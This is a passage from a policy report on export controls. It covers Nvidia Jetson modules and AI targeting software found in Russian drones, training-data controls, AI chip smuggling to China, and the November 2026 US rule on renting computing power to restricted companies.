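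The panel also judged that Iran's drone programme was almost certainly smaller and less capable than it would have been without sanctions. Its best evidence concerned Iran's defence spending rather than its access to parts. That spending peaked at around $27 billion in 2012, then fell sharply under broad sanctions on oil, shipping and banking. Iran still developed the Shahed while spending was down, perhaps partly because the drone was cheap.

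Defenders of the controls have better evidence than critics on the Russian economy, because imports and company revenues fell measurably. Their case is weaker for drones. The controls probably made each drone more expensive, but no study has measured how long they delayed production, so the claim that they delayed it is still a guess.

### Are catch-all controls the best chance?

The panel thought that catch-all controls offered the best chance of keeping drone parts from Iran, because so many of the parts were not on any control list. Such controls give a government the legal power to stop a suspicious order for an ordinary chip, which it might otherwise have to let through.

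That argument is good when the government has the information, but much weaker when the exporter has to recognize a suspicious sale. Texas Instruments alone makes tens of billions of chips a year, and a distributor may stock 100,000 different components, each with dozens of civilian uses. The engines in two other Iranian drones come from a manufacturer better known for snowmobiles, whose dealers have little experience of spotting military buyers.

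The American and European lists of 2023 now do part of what catch-all controls did, because a listed part needs a licence for Iran even if the seller suspects nothing. Catch-all controls are now most useful against diversion through third countries. According to Conflict Armament Research, EU law is weak here because it emphasises where the user is and pays less attention to cases in which the stated use changes. Hayes proposes a new control that would cover both listed and unlisted goods, starting with drone parts, whenever the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a prohibited use. It would work best if governments also told exporters what they had learned from wreckage. The few large distributors that recur in the tracing work are an obvious place to start, since checking them is far more manageable than watching every sale.

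Hayes acknowledges that no Western catch-all control can stop a Chinese company from selling a Chinese part to Russia or Iran. The panel's advice was therefore sounder in 2022, when one inspection found that American companies had made 82 per cent of the parts examined in recovered Iranian drones. It is less sound for parts that Russia now buys from Chinese makers, but it still makes sense for components with no good Chinese substitute. Nvidia's Jetson computer, which lets some Russian drones recognise targets, is a better candidate for such a control than a voltage converter.

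## The Nvidia minicomputer and the targeting software in Russian drones

The Jetson Orin is a computer module, smaller than a credit card, that the American chip designer Nvidia sells for robots and smart cameras. Since 2025 Ukrainian examiners have reported finding it in at least four kinds of Russian weapon, including a version of the Shahed-136. Unlike most foreign parts in the wreckage, the Jetson runs AI models, so these finds are evidence of how well export controls have worked on AI hardware, though only on a cheap and common kind.

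### What examiners found in the wreckage

Russia was using Nvidia computers in drones before the Orin finds. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, lists smuggled Jetson modules among the parts of the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had recorded roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported an Orin in the V2U, a propeller drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Russia had shown the V2U publicly in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was near Sumy in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who inspects wreckage and later became an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister,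 estimated that by mid-May Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

Later in June 2025, the intelligence service described a Shahed-136 from a new MS series, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) lists an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin and an Iranian satellite-navigation unit that resists jamming. Other accounts give the drone's marking as MS001.

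Two more finds became public in August 2026, one in the S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile, and the other in the Molniya, a small drone resembling a model aeroplane. Russia had been testing the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July one exploded near a petrol station there and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed the drone had selected its final target without a human, according to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

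| Weapon | Ukrainian report | What examiners found with the Jetson Orin | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | June 2025 | Camera, stored terrain images, laser rangefinder | Yes, through a Ukrainian mobile network |
| Shahed-136, MS series | June 2025 | Infrared camera, jam-resistant satellite navigation | Yes, a radio modem |
| S-71M missile | August 2026 | No other AI equipment reported | Not reported |
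| Molniya | August 2026 | Camera, terrain images, code listing types of target | None found |

The identification of the hardware is secure for the Molniya, because reporters photographed the modules in two of the drones and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. The identification for the other three weapons depends on Ukrainian intelligence, which has published photographs of many of the parts. For the missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) states only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

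### The price, Nvidia's reply and the resale route

iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249, which is the list price of a basic Orin developer kit. Kramer puts the modules at a few hundred dollars. If Russia kept launching 50 V2Us a day and each had one board, it would need about 18,000 boards a year, at a cost of roughly $4.5 million. For larger drones the price hardly matters. A smuggler who charged ten times the list price would add less than 4 per cent to a Geran that costs $70,000. Controls that mainly raise prices are therefore unlikely to keep the Jetson out of long-range drones.

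In 2025 Nvidia described the modules as "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups" and promised to cut off any distributor that broke American export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. A year later the company repeated that it does not sell the product in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely and said it could not track every device after the sale, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

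No public source names the trader who supplied any of these modules. The V2U's Jetson is mounted on a board made by Leetop, a Chinese company, so the module may have gone to China in a legal sale before someone diverted it. United24 Media names one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers of V2U components in general. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

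The Insider cites markings that date the missile's module to March 2025, three years after the coalition's restrictions began, so Russia is not just using up old stock. Within 17 months, the module had left the factory, passed through the resale chain, gone into a missile and reached Ukrainian examiners.

Those markings could also make Nvidia's threat to distributors more credible. Nvidia may be able to use them to trace a module to its first buyer, as other manufacturers have done with their products, though that buyer may have resold it in good faith. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* argues for closer monitoring of resellers and distributors, which would cover more of the later sales but also affect a very large number of ordinary customers. Two Western makers of military drones, Helsing and Skydio, also use Jetson computers, according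 to Calibre Defence, so Nvidia could not withdraw the product without harming Ukraine's suppliers.

### What the computer does in a drone

Ukraine can jam the satellite navigation that guides the original Shahed. A drone with a human pilot can follow a moving target, but jamming can break its radio link, and the enemy can target the pilot. A camera and a small computer on board can make a drone less vulnerable to both kinds of jamming because they don't need an outside signal.

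The first of the computer's two jobs is navigation. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the terrain along the route. During the flight, software finds the picture that best matches what the camera records and uses it to correct the drone's estimate of its position. The V2U stores its pictures on a 128-gigabyte drive, and its downward-facing laser may help by measuring the shape of the ground.

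The second job is recognition. Before the drone flies, developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can distinguish categories such as "river" and "military truck". They usually do this on much larger computers. The Jetson only has to run the trained network on each camera image and pass the position of any likely match to the steering system.

Many Russian and Ukrainian drones use image recognition only for the "last mile". A pilot selects a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it if the radio link fails during the dive. In an autonomous attack, the software also selects the target. The same board can run either program, so export controls on the hardware cannot block one use without blocking the other.

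Neither job requires the drone to interpret its surroundings very well. On 6 July the Molniya hit a wall after failing to fly round a building beside the petrol station.

### How autonomous the drones were

"Fully autonomous" has a narrow meaning in the Zaporizhzhia case. Human operators chose the petrol station and programmed the route. The software then identified a particular object to hit, probably propane tanks, without an operator's confirmation, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). This involves more autonomy than last-mile homing but much less than roaming a city in search of victims.

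There is good evidence that no one was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. An operator can also steer a drone without radio, through a fibre-optic cable that it trails, but none of the accounts mentions one.

The original Shahed has no pilot either, so the absence of one does not prove that the software selected a target. The contents of the computer are better evidence. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its terrain images and code. They say the code lists the kinds of object the network had learned to recognise and attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is better proof, since the module, a Jetson, could equally be used for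 last-mile homing.

All the experts who examined the code were working with Ukrainian officials, and no outside laboratory has published an analysis of it. The wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the drone that killed the three people, although the examiners said they had inspected it. That drone crashed before it reached its target, so the claim that it was aiming for the propane tanks is an inference from the code and the flight path. A log of what the software detected in the drone's last seconds would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

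Russia has therefore almost certainly put an AI computer in drones that fly without a radio link, and the software could probably select targets. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the software did so in this attack.

The case for the other weapons is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but an operator can also fly it by video over the mobile network. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then attacked vehicles near a postal depot and people at a market. Long War Journal notes that if the software selected those targets, it either could not tell civilians from soldiers or had been set to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. But an operator watching the video could have selected them instead.

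Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, called the MS-series Shahed a "digital predator" and claimed that it picks the most valuable target and adapts to changes. The intelligence service claimed only that the computer can compare camera images with stored models to home in on targets or select them. The radio modem suggests that operators wanted to watch the video and perhaps control the drone.

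The technology was nonetheless advancing. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published an assessment of both sides' efforts titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Bondar considers an attack thirteen months later the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine has tested similar software in Crimea.

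### Why the chip rules do not cover the board

The October 2023 American performance rule for data-centre AI chips scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they pack their performance into a small enough area.

*Drones autónomos Nvidia IA* (Blanco, 2026) gives the Jetson Orin's speed as up to 100 trillion operations a second. Nvidia quotes such figures for 8-bit operations, so the highest possible score is 800, half of the lower threshold. The true score is probably nearer 400, because the advertised speed assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation, a shortcut the rule does not count. Jetson Orin is a family of modules, and the 100-trillion figure probably belongs to a more expensive model than the $249 kit, which would score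 even lower. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, scores almost 16,000.

The rule does not cover the Jetson because it aims to restrict the training of large AI models, which takes far more computing than recognising a propane tank. A threshold low enough to cover the Jetson would also cover many gaming graphics cards, so the Commerce Department would have to process licence applications for products sold in ordinary shops.

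The coalition's restrictions on Russia and catch-all controls still apply to the Jetson board, so sending one to a Russian drone factory is illegal. An H100 needs a licence to go to China, so an official may examine the sale, but a Jetson can usually go there without a licence.

Russia might also manage without Nvidia. Chinese companies make AI boards too, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) found that Russian developers were relying more and more on Chinese components for AI drones. Nvidia's product keeps appearing in Russian drones, perhaps because so much existing software runs on it or only because it is easy to get. Switching would mean adapting and retesting the software, which would probably take Russia some months. No one has published evidence of how well a replacement would work in these drones.

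### What Russia has to develop for itself

Much of the software in an autonomous drone is free. Anyone can download autopilot programs that keep an aircraft stable and follow a route, and neural networks that already recognise common objects. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in a 2026 backgrounder that developers usually share the underlying algorithms openly because every AI system uses them.

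To turn these programs into a weapon, developers still have to decide what the network should recognise, collect and label suitable pictures, train the network, connect it to the drone's steering and test the result. Ordinary photographs of trucks are little help in training a network to recognise a camouflaged truck through an infrared camera on a diving drone. Developers also need to know how the system fails under smoke, snow or jamming, which requires tacit knowledge as much as data.

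Russia can gain both in combat. Beskrestnov wrote in 2026 that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. Ruzic describes a similar cycle for the Lancet, in which each strike yields data for the next production run and the manufacturer responds to operators' complaints within weeks. The V2U's mobile link makes this easier because it can send pictures back before the drone explodes. A Molniya without an antenna is harder to jam but returns no pictures, so its developers would need footage from another drone or reports from the ground to learn why it missed.

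Training material can also come from outside combat. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thinks developers trained the fatal Molniya's software in virtual reality. If so, they may have needed few real pictures. Choosing petrol stations as targets would also have made training easier, because they stand still, look much alike and appear in many public photographs. Ukrainian officials do not know why Russia chose them for the tests. Success against petrol stations would not show that the software could find moving military vehicles, which would be harder targets.

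### How export law treats the software and data

Export law was written mainly for physical goods, and it applies to AI software only indirectly. According to SIPRI, international control lists generally cover software that was "specially designed or modified" for a listed product, and technical information that is "required" for the product to reach the performance level at which controls apply. Both tests depend on a link to a particular product, and governments interpret them differently. Information in the public domain is generally exempt.

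The results for the parts of a targeting system are roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | How Russia can get it | Likely treatment in export law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms and general vision networks | Free download | Exempt if public |
| Basic autopilot software | Free download | Exempt if public |
| Unlabelled pictures | Public sources and its own drones | Usually not controlled |
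| Labelled pictures of military targets | Its own combat flights or simulations | Controlled if "required" for a listed weapon |
| Trained targeting network | Its own training | Controlled if "specially designed" for a listed weapon |
| Help with integration and testing | Its own engineers and soldiers | May count as technical assistance |

Controls therefore become stricter as a general program comes closer to being a weapon. That makes sense, because a ban on general vision software would also affect hospitals, farms and car makers. According to SIPRI, many arms companies collect and label their own data, which helps enforcement by making it easier to show that the data or the finished model serves a particular weapon. But a general model sold for many purposes may work in a weapon without meeting either test.

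Catch-all controls could cover such a model, but in the international standard that SIPRI describes, the military catch-all applies only to countries under a UN arms embargo. Russia is not under one and can veto any proposal to impose one, so controls on exporting unlisted software to Russia depend on the laws of individual governments and the EU.

Enforcement is also difficult because an engineer can email a trained network abroad. Investigators would have to reconstruct the transfer from computer records. Some researchers and small companies may not realise that sending a file can count as an export.

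Separate American arms-export regulations cover weapons technology, and Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats it as an open question whether algorithms, training data and model weights count as controlled "technical data" under them. The United States has been relaxing its rules for civilian drones. In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed national security controls on software and technology for certain drones that fly for less than three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). The previous limit was 30 minutes. The Export Compliance Training Institute says the controls were removed because comparable drones were already available around the world.

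A battery-powered V2U has an estimated range of 40 to 80 kilometres and almost certainly flies for less than three hours, whereas a Shahed can fly for more than five. The new limit may therefore leave software for small attack drones with fewer controls than software for long-range ones, even though Russia has tested autonomy most on small drones. The change mainly eases sales to the third countries through which goods are diverted. It does not open the Russian market, because restrictions on military users remain.

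SIPRI proposes that governments specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, and suggests fully autonomous weapons as a candidate. Governments could also publish guidance on the two legal tests, add particular kinds of AI to the control lists and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. They may find it difficult to agree on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross opposes AI weapons that operate without human control, while some experts argue that a weapon able to recognise its target is safer than an ordinary shell. Ukraine, which the coalition supports, is developing such weapons too.

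### The proposal to control military training data

In February 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed shifting the focus of export controls from widely available hardware to specialised military training data. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), a summary of RAND's report, the main reason is that the United States no longer has a monopoly on AI or drone technology, so strict hardware controls may weaken American manufacturers and push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. RAND also recommended giving the Commerce Department's export-control bureau more money and technical expertise.

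ChatGPT wrote a longer account of the report, *RAND's message is bracing* from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, which makes it a weak source for the details. The account describes the proposal as speculative and gives examples of the data RAND had in mind, such as recordings of drones dodging fire or flying without satellite navigation. Such data have few civilian uses and are hard to buy, so controlling them would harm ordinary trade less than controlling the Jetson. The rules might also cover models trained on the data.

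The proposal addresses the problem of the $249 board well, but it would be hard to carry out. Officials would have to define military training data and recognise it when it was mixed with other pictures. They would also have to work out whether a finished network had learned from it, which may be impossible from the network alone. A developer could also replace some of the restricted data with simulations.

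The proposed licence requirement would do little against Russia, which collects its own data every day, and it could not stop Russia from giving a trained network to Iran or North Korea. The proposal makes more sense for China, which has strong AI developers but has not fought a war of this kind. Western manufacturers have been testing drones in Ukraine under a government programme since July 2025, so they too may hold data that China would want. Even for China, the requirement would cover only the data that someone in the West decided to send.

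An enemy can also get data and software from crashed drones, without any export. Ukrainian examiners read the terrain images and target types from the Zaporizhzhia module, and Russian intelligence has studied captured Bumblebees, Ukrainian drones that use AI guidance for their final attack. According to Ruzic, Bumblebees had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. For a developer who wants to keep a targeting network from the other side, encrypting it before every flight is more useful than an export licence.

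## Data-centre AI chips, smuggling and rented computing power

A data-centre AI chip costs about a hundred times as much as the Jetson board in Russian drones, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them, so these chips should be easier to control than drone parts. Smugglers have still moved large numbers of them to China, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent them abroad without breaking American export rules. There is much less evidence about these chips in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

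### Few suppliers and large purchases

Governments have few companies to watch in the AI chip supply chain. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a policy review, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in late 2025, with 67 per cent from Nvidia's chips, 18 per cent from Google's and 11 per cent from Amazon's. Chip production is similarly concentrated at TSMC, and five companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of chip-making machines.

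Large purchases are also conspicuous. Nvidia's H100 has typically sold for about $30,000, so 10,000 of them cost about $300 million, excluding the building. Each chip can draw 700 watts, and 10,000 of them, with the rest of the servers and the cooling, need about 15 megawatts, as much as some 12,000 American homes. Operators also need fast networking equipment to make the chips work together on one model, and they usually want repairs and software updates from the manufacturer. One diverted voltage converter can go into another drone, but fifty diverted chips are little help to a developer who wants to train a leading model.

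These obstacles are smaller when the buyer's own government tolerates the purchase. The operators of a large data centre in China do not need to hide it, and American officials who find it on satellite images still cannot inspect it. The size of an order therefore helps expose smuggling mainly at the point of sale, and even there a smuggler can order in the name of a data centre in a country where such orders are normal.

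### The smuggling cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged scheme to send servers to China. They did not charge the company itself. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left.

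Taiwanese prosecutors have also brought indictments over servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers, so prosecutors there can investigate close to the start of the supply chain. US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by mid-November 2026, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The alleged smuggling in those cases is worth billions of dollars.

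The statement mainly concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026, and the joint statement five days later announced none. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police had found no offence but that investigations continued.

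Reports differ on the sums involved. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of which may have involved chips that went to China. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a figure of more than $7 billion for sales to China. The larger figure may include chips that never left South-East Asia, but no court has tested either figure.

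It is also unclear what the offence would be. If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, that was ordinary diversion. But *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that officials also suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access. Renting out chips that stayed in Singapore or Malaysia was generally legal at the time. The company's ownership could matter too, because exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (CM Trade Law, 2026) says officials reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while the two departments call it Singaporean. If it had a Chinese parent, selling it the chips could have been illegal even if they never moved again.

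The case shows one advantage of a dominant supplier. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for its records. Megaspeed could not simply switch to another maker of the same chips, whereas the maker of the Garpiya drone found another source of engines when it needed one. The prosecution has been much slower. More than two years have passed since the investigation began, and any chips that reached China in 2024 have probably already provided much of their useful computing.

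### Estimates of the number smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because people outside the trade can observe so little of it.

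Nvidia was also legally selling China a weakened chip, the H20. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell China more than a million H20s that year. On these figures, one chip was smuggled for every seven sold legally. But an H20 has only about a seventh of the computing power of an H100, by the performance score in the American rules. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, they would have added about as much raw computing power as all the legal sales.

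The criminal cases offer a rough check on the estimate. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. The two figures for Megaspeed correspond to 140,000 and 240,000 chips. These purchases cannot confirm the central estimate, because they were spread over more than one year and nobody has shown how many of the chips entered China, but they do suggest that the bottom of the range is too low.

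Legal sales could have grown much larger in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began to consider licences for better chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the volume at half of what the seller ships to American customers. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a data-centre contractor's blog post that summarises CNAS research, this could allow 850,000 H200s, while Chinese production is equivalent to about 390,000. The 850,000 figure is six times the central smuggling estimate for 2024, but it is a ceiling on licences and does not show how many chips China received.

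By November 2026, Chinese buyers were evidently still short of AI chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, and that both rented chips and export-compliant cards were becoming scarce. High prices are some evidence that the controls restrict supply. But strong demand for AI chips everywhere would also raise prices, and we cannot separate the two causes from the black-market price alone.

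### Renting instead of buying

When a company rents computing power, no chip crosses a border. The export-control bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power in this way, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing. So a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could still use thousands of them in Japan or Indonesia.

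Some Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes how INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, gained access to 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection under contracts worth $1.2 billion. Because companies could legally rent this many chips, smuggling made sense mainly for customers who needed the chips at home, either for secrecy or because they feared losing access to rented ones.

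Foreign cloud providers faced a real risk of being cut off. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told them that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China. One provider said this would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A revenue quota is a crude security measure, because a provider with $10 billion in revenue could still take $4.9 billion of it from Chinese customers. But Nvidia could impose the quota without waiting for a law, because it controlled the supply of chips.

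### The rule of November 2026

The US government followed within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect immediately on 19 November as an interim final rule, with public comment open until January. It uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Its most important provisions cover data centres and five countries where officials fear diversion, and repeal an earlier worldwide system.

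Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

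"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that American rules use to compare chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked to work as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives an earlier White House estimate that 26.9 million points correspond to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. On that basis, the limit is about 760 H100s, or a few hundred Blackwell chips, which score more than twice as high. The INF Tech and Tencent deals would both exceed it several times over.

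If a Japanese operator wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 800 of them to a Chinese AI company, the seller needs a licence because 800 is above the limit. This part of the rule does not apply if the Chinese company wants only 700. If the operator buys the chips for Japanese customers and signs up the Chinese company a year later, the operator itself must get the licence before changing how the chips are used. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

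That threat is probably the government's best tool against foreign operators, because they will want newer chips. The government's legal claim over chips already abroad is less certain. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past deployments contestable. Nvidia nonetheless warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

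Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. This spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can train language models. An operator relying on the exemption would have to know what its customer was running.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the example above, the chips would need a licence if the data centre were in Malaysia instead of Japan, even if it had no Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau has threatened import restrictions and stricter export rules against governments that tolerate evasion. Another provision makes it harder for chip designers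 in restricted countries to have foreign factories make advanced chips by giving assurances that the chips are not for AI.

Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured countries and small orders, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal spares most countries a licensing system that industry and several allies had opposed. It also means that smugglers who can no longer use Malaysia may try a country outside the list of five.

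### Who is covered besides China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. A Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai therefore counts as Russian, and a data centre there would need licensed chips to rent the subsidiary more than the permitted amount of computing power.

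The rule works better for Chinese companies than for those from the other three states. Tencent has a well-known headquarters and wants thousands of chips. A front company set up for a Russian arms maker might have no visible Russian parent, and the exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows, as it does with catch-all controls on drone parts. The threshold is also generous for a customer who wants only to run a model, not train one. Other laws fill part of that gap. The Treasury's comprehensive embargo on Iran, for example, keeps American cloud companies from serving customers there, but a foreign provider may be less careful.

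### Checking where the chips are

American Action Forum says AI chip smuggling persists mainly because enforcers cannot track the chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee has passed, would require stronger tracking and make chip companies report suspected misuse.

Location checks could work by timing messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

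The method could distinguish Malaysia from China, but it is not precise enough to identify a building. A dummy server like those described in the Super Micro indictment could not answer, because it would have no key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional location software for customers, so the basic idea is technically practical.

One objection is that someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to extract its key and use it to answer the checks from another machine. An owner can also disconnect the chip from the network. The missed check would alert the manufacturer, but investigators would still have to find out whether the chip had been smuggled, had stopped working or was in a secure facility that allows no outside connection. Chips sold before the system existed would need an update, which a smuggler would have good reason to refuse.

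Customers may also distrust hardware that sends information to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia has argued publicly against building remote "kill switches" into its chips. A location check does not require a kill switch, but foreign buyers may not believe that, and they could turn to Huawei if its chips become good enough.

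On balance, the checks look worthwhile for large new shipments to countries with a record of diversion. Investigators would learn within days that a chip had gone missing, whereas in the Megaspeed inquiry they needed records and a visit. But the checks could not have prevented INF Tech's rental, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

### Checking who rents them

Customer checks address that problem. Banks must already identify their clients and look for suspicious transactions. A cloud provider could similarly check who owns a customer, who pays and how much computing power related accounts use together. The new rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on ownership and control. The January rule on sales to China similarly requires exporters to list any intended remote users in Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries, and to verify the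 buyer's customer checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

Unlike the distributor of a drone part, a provider deals with the customer every day and can stop the service in minutes. A customer near the threshold is also hard to overlook, because 750 H100s would cost more than $1 million a month at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour. That is enough to justify asking for company registers and speaking to the owners.

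The main objection is that a customer can stay under the limit by splitting its demand among several data centres. Ten unlinked sites with 700 H100s each could apparently provide 7,000 chips without triggering the rule. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and linking the sites would bring them under the rule. It would work well for running finished models or many small experiments. A central register of large customers could reveal such splitting, but it would somewhat reduce their privacy and commercial secrecy.

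Providers object to the expense and to losing legitimate business. Small providers may be unable to trace an owner through several jurisdictions, and providers that barely check their customers will attract those whom others turn away. The 2009 and 2014 opinions leave the bureau's authority over remote access open to dispute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would make that authority explicit if enacted, but it would not give the bureau more inspectors.

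### Chips in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia bought data-centre AI chips openly before the 2022 invasion. By late 2021 the internet company Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them, and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, had one with more than 700. The A100 has about a third of the H100's performance score, so by that measure the four machines equal about 1,400 H100s.

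The best-documented later purchase went through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, based on trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August. The model holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipment contained almost 8,900 chips if every server was fully equipped. The average price of $270,000 is plausible for a full machine, but customs records do not prove what was inside. India is not one of the five countries in the new rule.

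Together these figures suggest that Russia could have the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. The true total could be lower, because some of the older chips may have failed, or higher, because the figure for Indian shipments covers only five months of one company's trade. There is no evidence that a single Russian organisation controls all of these chips.

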